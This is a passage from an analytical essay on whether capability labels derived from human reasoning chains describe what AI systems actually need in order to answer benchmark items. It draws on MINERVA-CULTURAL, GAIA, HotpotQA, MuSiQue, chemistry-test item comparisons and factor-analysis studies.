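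### Errors hidden behind earlier errors

A model that gets the first step wrong may never reach the later ones, as with Model B and the dough. *MINERVA-CULTURAL* (Singh, Nagrani and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by supplying corrections one round at a time. The benchmark has 2,400 open-ended questions about videos from 18 regions, on subjects such as local festivals and sports. Local experts wrote the questions and reasoning chains in their own languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.1%, compared with 95.2% for people.

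A language model first turns each human chain into an evidence graph. Each point in the graph is a single piece of evidence, and an arrow from one point to another means that the second depends on the first. The graphs have five pieces of evidence on average. In the board-game question above, the numbers around one settlement would be one point and those around the other a second, with arrows from both to the sum. The model being tested could then misread one settlement and still get credit for the other.

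The researchers then repeat three steps:

1. Compare the model trace with the graph, following each branch until a piece of evidence is missing.
2. Decide whether the model has made an error or taken a valid alternative route, and classify any error.
3. Give the model the evidence it found and the correct version of what it missed, then ask the question again and check the rest of the graph.

Singh and colleagues applied this to 490 wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 524 from GPT-5, on 878 questions from six regions. These are the errors per 100 questions:

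| Type of error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the wrong part of the video | 30.0 | 47.5 |
| Missing an object or event that is there | 37.5 | 31.1 |
| Getting an object's properties wrong | 10.9 | 8.8 |
| Inventing or overcounting something | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Reasoning | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Lacking outside knowledge | 5.5 | 6.8 |

Singh and colleagues attribute about 75% of failures to the first four types, which are errors of perception. But about 63% of the evidence in the graphs is something to see or hear at a particular time, so perception would account for most of the errors even if every piece of evidence were equally likely to cause one.

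About 22% of Gemini's errors appeared only after the first round. These included 78 of its roughly 223 reasoning errors, or about a third, so stopping at the first mistake would underestimate how often the model reasons badly.

Gemini 2.5 Pro also built the graphs, classified the errors and wrote the hints, including those for its own answers. When people checked its classifications for 60 questions, they agreed with 88.5%. The models eventually solved 99.7% of the questions within five rounds, but this doesn't show that they could do the later steps, because each graph ends with the answer, so a hint that corrects the last step reveals the answer.

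### When a valid solution doesn't match the chain

One objection to all this scoring is that a model may solve the item differently from the person who wrote the chain. If the model's trace converts to improper fractions and the chain borrows, a comparison will show a missing step even though the trace contains no error.

Nagrani and colleagues reply that video questions leave less room for this than mathematics or programming, because every solver has to find the right part of the video and extract the same key information from it. This is a reasonable argument about which part of the video a solver needs, but solvers don't always use the same abilities once they find it. One question about the board game Risk asks for the average number of troops in green's territories when the orange player takes control of Australia. The human chain counts ten territories and adds up the troops in each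 to get 27. VLX-VR found nearly the same moment but read the totals from the green player's on-screen panel instead of counting and adding. Both routes give 2.7.

Even the starting time can vary without changing the answer. In the dough question, the woman mixes with a spoon from 01:11 and starts working by hand at 01:21. A solver who counts from 01:21 gets 79 seconds and halves this to about 40. The closest option is still 45 seconds, but a strict judge would mark the starting time as wrong.

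Singh and colleagues found valid alternative routes in only 2% of questions. The true share is probably higher, because they examined only wrong answers and a model that takes a valid alternative route will usually get the answer right. To measure it, researchers could apply the same procedure to correct answers and have people check the traces that don't match the human chain. If they collected chains from several people for each question, they could also score each trace against the closest chain.

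### When the trace doesn't explain the answer

A trace that matches the human chain may not show how the model reached its answer, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They found that 96.2% of VLX-VR's traces on correctly answered questions were consistent with the human chains. But the model's training rewarded agreement with reference traces, so it may have learned to write accounts that resemble them.

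Sometimes a model's answer clearly contradicts its trace. One question asks how the colour of some letters changes when a player adds them to the word "ZING". The correct answer is yellow to green. VLX-VR's trace concluded that they turned from green to red, which was one of the options, but the model chose "yellow to red". A judge could identify that the model followed a later colour change in its trace, but that error alone doesn't explain the answer.

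Gemini 2.0 Flash got 46.5% of MINERVA's questions right when it answered directly and 51.2% when it reasoned first, so writing out steps does help on average. But these scores don't show which steps contributed to a particular answer. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by giving the model a human-written step as a hint and comparing its answers with and without it, because they then don't have to trust the model's trace. They still learn only what the model can do with the hint, which may differ from what it did without one.

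## When an AI system reaches the answer by another route

A human chain shows one way to reach an answer, but readers usually take a capability label to mean that nobody can reach the answer without that ability. Every 1 in a Q-matrix has that meaning in the DINA model. The claim fails for schoolchildren who subtract mixed numbers by converting them to improper fractions instead of borrowing. It probably fails more often for AI systems, which can have routes that people lack.

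An AI system can get the same answer as an annotator without taking any of the annotator's steps, even if the annotator recorded every step honestly and completely. Better reasoning chains would therefore not resolve this objection.

### What it means for an item to require an ability

Let R be the set of routes open to a particular solver on a particular item, and let A(r) be the set of abilities that route r uses. The item requires an ability of that solver only if every route uses it:

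required abilities = the intersection of A(r) over all routes r in R

A route is open if the solver has the inputs, tools and stored facts the route requires, even if the solver lacks one of the skills. If a missing skill closed a route, a student who can't do fractions at all would have no open routes, and we couldn't use the definition to identify what that student needs to learn.

One question in GAIA, the benchmark for AI assistants, comes with a photograph of a pint of ice cream. It asks how far the butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. Ignoring any other routes, the required abilities depend on who is answering:

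| Solver | Ways to get the standard | Abilities in every route |
|---|---|---|
| Person with a browser who doesn't know the standard | Look it up | Reading the picture, web browsing, calculating |
| AI system with a browser that has memorised the standard | Look it up or recall it | Reading the picture, calculating |
| The same system without a browser | Recall it | Reading the picture, recalling the standard, calculating |

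An extra route to the answer can remove abilities from the list but never add any. Losing a route can add abilities, as it does for the system in the last row. A label such as "requires web browsing" is therefore incomplete without the solver and the tools.

A benchmark developer might reasonably intend a label loosely, to mean that solvers without the ability will fail most of the time. The label's value then depends on how often other routes work. Suppose an item is labeled "combining facts from two texts", and we start with even odds that a system has this ability. If systems with the ability answer correctly 90% of the time and systems without it only 5% of the time, one correct answer raises the probability that the system has the ability to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%. If a shortcut lets systems without the ability succeed 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 60%. More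 items of the same kind may not help much, because a shortcut that works on one will often work on the others.

### GAIA's questions without the tools

GAIA's capability labels come from the tools that annotators logged while answering their own questions. In 2023, Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4 with and without tools and broke down the scores on the easiest level by capability. If the labelled capabilities were necessary, a model with no browser should have scored zero on the web questions, and one that couldn't open files should have scored zero on the file questions.

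Models without tools correctly answered some GAIA questions that called for web browsing or involved images or other media. Mialon and colleagues attribute the successes on web questions mostly to the models combining facts they had memorised. They attribute the others to tasks that can be solved in a different way from the annotators'. Many of these successes are unlikely to be lucky guesses, because GAIA is not multiple choice.

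The developers had expected something like this. They wrote in the caption to their chart of capabilities that "AI systems might proceed differently", and they chose not to publish a more detailed list because different combinations of capabilities work equally well for most questions. They had also tried to prevent memorisation by choosing answers unlikely to appear in plain text in the training data, but this protects only the final answer. Another question is based on NASA's astronomy picture for 21 January 2006, which shows two astronauts. The task is to find who in the smaller one's astronaut group spent the least time in space. Perhaps no web page states the answer, but plenty of pages list the members of a group and their flights.

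People can take shortcuts on GAIA too. Mialon and colleagues typed the questions into a search engine and checked whether they could work out the answer from the first page of results. This sometimes worked at the easiest level. When it did, a log with several steps lists more steps than even a person needs.

The other routes can't have accounted for many correct answers in 2023, when GPT-4 scored only 15% overall even with tools, compared with 92% for people. Even a score of zero wouldn't have ruled out other routes, because GPT-4 could have taken one and made a mistake. Later models have memorised more and have better tools, so the labels are probably a worse guide to what those models need.

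### Multi-hop questions that needed only one hop

Reading comprehension researchers had a similar problem with HotpotQA, a benchmark from 2018. Its questions are supposed to be "multi-hop", meaning that a reader has to combine facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. In one common version, a system receives ten paragraphs, two of which contain the necessary facts.

Suppose a question asks for the birth year of the founder of a certain magazine. The intended route is to find the founder's name in one paragraph and the birth year in another. But if only one of the ten paragraphs mentions a magazine founder's birth year, a system can pick out that year without learning who founded that magazine.

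Min and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that could make only one hop. It scored 67 out of 100 on F1, which here measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of the correct one. The best multi-hop models of the time scored about the same. The team also found that people could still answer over 80% of the questions when some of the necessary paragraphs were hidden.

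The second result matters for human chains. A person who had all the paragraphs might well have used two of them and accurately recorded two hops. But that person could also have reached the answer in one hop, and nobody would have known this without hiding a paragraph.

Trivedi and colleagues (2020) measured the problem more directly in *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* "DiRe" stands for disconnected reasoning, in which a model uses the supporting facts separately without connecting them. They tested how well a model can do when it sees the facts only in separate parts. XLNet, a large model at the time, scored 72 F1 on HotpotQA, but only 18 of those points depended on combining facts, roughly as many as for a much simpler model.

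XLNet could have earned the other 54 points without connecting the facts. The test can't establish that it did so when it had all the facts together, but the possibility alone is a problem for a benchmark developer, because most of the score is then not evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

Trivedi and colleagues (2022) then tried to block the shortcuts with a new benchmark, MuSiQue. They joined two single-hop questions only if the second depended on the answer to the first, and they used models to filter out combinations that failed this test. In the magazine example, they would want a second question that a model can't answer without knowing the founder's name. The resulting 25,000 questions need two to four hops. A single-hop model scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier benchmarks, and the gap between people and models was about three times as large. A stricter version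 adds similar-looking questions that have no answer in the text, so a model also has to detect when a fact is missing.

The filters caught the shortcuts available to the models the researchers used, but a language model that has memorised Wikipedia has other shortcuts. It may recall both facts and combine them, which is still multi-hop reasoning but involves no reading. Or, if its training text included the founder's birth year next to the magazine's name, it may recall the answer in one step.

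Later studies suggest that newer models still take shortcuts, though less crude ones. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya and colleagues (2024) added plausible chains of facts that led to wrong answers, and the F1 scores of large language models fell by up to 45%. The models mostly ignored misleading words but had trouble with misleading lines of reasoning. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite recent evidence that models sometimes know the facts a task requires but rely on surface cues instead, or rely on memory when the prompt already contains enough information. A drop after adding distractors is ambiguous, however, because a careful reader can also find a question harder when more of the text looks relevant.

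### How people's and models' written reasoning differs

The multi-hop studies infer a model's route from its answers. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* looks at what models and people say while solving problems. The version from November 2025 compares about 192,000 traces from 18 models with 54 human think-alouds, a much smaller human sample than the 1,346 transcripts discussed earlier. (Its introduction also gives the number of model traces as 170,000.)

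The study looks for 28 elements of reasoning in each transcript. They fall into four groups:

- properties that good reasoning should have, such as logical consistency
- ways of managing one's own thinking, such as choosing a strategy or checking progress
- ways of organising information, for example by cause, time or position in space
- operations, such as working backwards from the goal or returning to an earlier step

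In the study's example, a child builds a spaceship from LEGO bricks. When the wing collapses, the child abandons that design and tries a shorter wing, which counts as backtracking. The researchers mark where each element appears and in what order.

People's transcripts contained more abstraction and reasoning about concepts, while models more often listed surface details and worked forward step by step. Models also used a narrower range of reasoning elements on open-ended problems, such as dilemmas, even though a wider range was associated with better results.

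This is good evidence that models write out different solutions from the ones people speak aloud. It is weaker evidence that they solve the problems differently, because a model may do some of its abstract reasoning without writing it down, and a person thinking aloud leaves out automatic steps. With only 54 human transcripts, a few talkative people could also strongly affect the comparison.

The researchers also tested this more directly by prompting models to follow the order of elements found in successful traces. For a diagnosis problem, this meant first choosing an approach, then considering which concepts were relevant, and then organising the possible causes. The largest improvement on complex problems was 66.7%. Performance on well-structured problems stayed about the same, possibly because models already had an adequate route. The improvement suggests that models can take a better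 route when someone describes it, but it doesn't show that the route is necessary.

The same study found that, of 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models, 55% considered sequential steps but only 8% considered working backwards from the goal. Researchers who take their list of abilities from this literature are likely to overlook working backwards in both people and models.

### Reading the labels as human demands only

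The most cautious response is to keep the labels but change the claim. "This item requires visual reasoning" becomes "people used visual reasoning to answer this item". If the chains are accurate, the new claim remains true even when an AI system reaches the answer another way.

Lin argues that a test validated on people may not be valid for a language model, which supports a limit of this kind. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) adds that the concept of the ability being tested may itself describe the model poorly, because psychologists developed it by studying people, who have bodies and social lives.

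Evidence from personality tests supports the concern. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) compared how answers to two questionnaires group together in people and in three language models, and did not find the human pattern in the models. But Lin also describes studies that got more coherent results by analysing models' free text, or by giving them detailed scenarios instead of abstract statements about themselves, so some of the mismatch may come from the questionnaire format. Personality questionnaires also have no correct answers, which makes them only an indirect guide to benchmarks.

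A comparison on ordinary exam questions is more relevant. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, gave a 22-question chemistry test to six chatbots, 20 times each, and compared the results with those of 931 high-school students. The average scores were similar, at 71% for the students and 76% for the chatbots, but some of the questions produced very different results:

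| Question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 48% |
| 15 | 78% | 37% |
| 17 | 48% | 98% |
| 20 | 55% | 100% |

Across all 22 questions, the students' and the chatbots' success rates have a correlation of about −0.07, calculated from the published figures. Knowing which questions were hard for students would have been almost no help in guessing which were hard for the chatbots.

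Differential item functioning, the method in the title, comes from research on fairness in testing. It compares members of two groups who did equally well on the rest of the test to see whether one group does better on a particular question. A mathematics question with complicated wording, for example, may disadvantage second-language speakers who are just as good at mathematics. Using the more selective of two versions of the method, Zeinfeld and colleagues flagged 10 of the 22 chemistry questions and 10 of 40 quantitative questions from a university entrance exam.

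These differences don't show which routes the chatbots took. The chatbots received the whole test as a PDF, so some of their errors may come from misreading a figure rather than from getting the chemistry wrong. Half the chatbots were older versions, and 20 runs of one model resemble each other far more than 20 students do. Still, if the students' difficulties came from particular abilities, labels for those abilities would predict the chatbots' mistakes poorly.

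Labels from human chains can sometimes still predict an AI system's results. GAIA bases its difficulty levels on how many steps and tools annotators used, and the AI systems of 2023 did worse at the higher levels. A long task gives any solver more chances to make a mistake, so a step count may transfer to AI systems better than the name of an ability does.

Most readers look at a benchmark to find out what a system can do, and they can't learn this from labels that describe only how people solve the questions. A developer could truthfully report that a system answered 90% of a set of questions that people solve by visual reasoning. But the system may have used a shortcut, so readers can't infer from that figure whether it will cope with a new task that has none.

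### Blocking the shortcuts

Developers who want to keep the stronger claim can try to close the other routes. They can remove an input and see whether systems still succeed, or rewrite items so that known shortcuts fail.

Removing an input is easy and gives a rough estimate of how many items have a shortcut. On MINERVA, where guessing gets 20% right, the best language model given a transcript of the speech but not the video got 29%. If it could answer some questions without guessing and guessed on the rest, it could answer (29 − 20)/(100 − 20), or about 11% of them. So around one question in nine may not require watching the video, even though the annotators who wrote the chains watched it.

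The test shows whether a system needs the input, but not how the system uses it. A system that fails without the photograph of the ice cream might read the butterfat content from the label, or it might recognise the brand and remember the figure. Only the first route requires the ability to read the label. A model's failure without the video also doesn't show that every other model would fail without it. Even with the video, some correct answers in MINERVA rested on poor reasoning, as with the numbers on the electrical connector.

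Rewriting an item can close a route more reliably, but it may also change what the item tests. To stop a system from recalling the federal butterfat standard, a developer could invent a standard for an imaginary country and attach a document that states it. No system could have memorised the invented standard, but the item would no longer require web browsing. To keep that requirement, the developer would have to publish the standard on a website, and it might then enter future models' training data.

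Rewriting a benchmark item may even change how people reason about it. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* describes Peter Wason's work on logic puzzles, in which people often fail to apply a rule to abstract material but succeed when the same puzzle is about a familiar social rule. It would therefore be safer to collect new human chains for rewritten items than to reuse the old labels, even when the logic is identical.

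Filtering items by difficulty doesn't solve the problem either. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, a large set of exam questions. According to *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), MMLU-Pro's developers selected items by difficulty but didn't check whether each item separated strong models from weak ones, or test statistically which items depend on knowledge and which on reasoning. A question can be hard because it requires several steps of inference, because it asks for an obscure fact, or because its answer key is wrong.

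Blocking shortcuts also makes benchmarks less natural. Mialon and colleagues admit that some of GAIA's questions sound artificial because they need many details to ensure that each has only one correct answer. An assistant that can either remember a fact or look it up is more useful than one that can only look it up, and a benchmark without familiar facts would not measure that advantage. Blocking the shortcuts that today's systems use also doesn't guarantee that later systems won't find others, so the work never ends.

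Even so, this is the most convincing of the three responses when the claim is about one well-defined ability and the developer controls the inputs. A single-hop model lost about 30 points on MuSiQue. This doesn't prove that every question needs several hops, but it does make a correct answer much stronger evidence of multi-hop reasoning.

### Revising the labels with evidence from AI systems

The remaining option is to treat the labels from human chains as a first draft and correct them with evidence from the AI systems. Educational testers already revise Q-matrices using students' answers. Zhang, Jin and Xue cite a study by Zhang and Rao (2026) in which a language model proposed a matrix and gave a short reason for each row. The researchers then refined the matrix using test takers' answers under the DINA model, and experts rated the reasons.

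Researchers could do something similar with AI systems' answers. If some systems keep solving one browsing question but fail all the others, that question's 1 for browsing in the Q-matrix is probably wrong for those systems. It may still be right for people, so the researchers should add a second row for the question instead of overwriting the first.

The scores of AI systems contain little information about separate abilities. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* tested the subject labels that MMLU's designers had assigned, assuming that science and mathematics questions depend more on reasoning and the others more on recalling facts. It estimated a separate ability for each group, and the two abilities correlated at 0.965, which means they share about 93% of their variation. The labels were still of some use, since two abilities predicted answers to new questions slightly better than one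 did. But with abilities this closely correlated, a statistical procedure would have very little information for deciding which questions belong in which group.

Another option is to ignore the labels and infer the abilities from the scores. *From Benchmarks to Skills*, by Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, does this with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of hidden variables that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. The method goes back to Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental task tended to do well on others. Maimon and colleagues applied it to the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found that a few factors accounted for most of the pattern. A closely related paper, *IQ Test for LLMs* (2025), reports eight skills.

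These factors are estimated from AI systems' results, without assumptions about how people solve the items. But like the columns of a Q-matrix estimated from answers, they have no names. Someone has to guess what the benchmarks that load most heavily on a factor have in common, and the guess will probably rely on how a person would solve them. Two benchmarks can also load on the same factor because they share an answer format or because both were in the larger models' training data. Human chains could help by showing whether the items behind a factor share any steps, although the models may have taken other steps.

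Evidence from inside a model avoids some of this guesswork. Wang and colleagues ran questions from 24 benchmarks through a small open model and recorded, at each layer, how widely the model spread its attention over the question and what share of its internal values were close to zero. They wanted to know whether benchmarks that mainly need recall produce different patterns from those that need inference or calculation. They call the measures descriptive and don't claim that the patterns cause the answers.

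Like the other studies of whole benchmarks, this one can't replace labels for individual items. Wang and colleagues also had to sort the benchmarks into recall and reasoning beforehand, based on their design and the operations most items require. Interpreting any difference in the internal measures as one between recall and reasoning therefore relies on the same kind of human judgement that the evidence was supposed to correct. A model might produce the "reasoning" pattern only because reasoning questions tend to be longer.

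Revised labels also lose much of their generality. A system that has memorised the butterfat standard needs a different row of the Q-matrix from one that hasn't, and an average label of 0.5 for web browsing would describe neither. Researchers would have to revise the labels for each new model and each time they gave an existing model a new tool. They could no longer use one set of labels to compare people with AI systems, because the same item would measure different abilities in each.

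Deleting a label because systems without the ability got the item right also risks circular reasoning. The new matrix will naturally fit those systems' answers better, so researchers need to test it on other systems and items.
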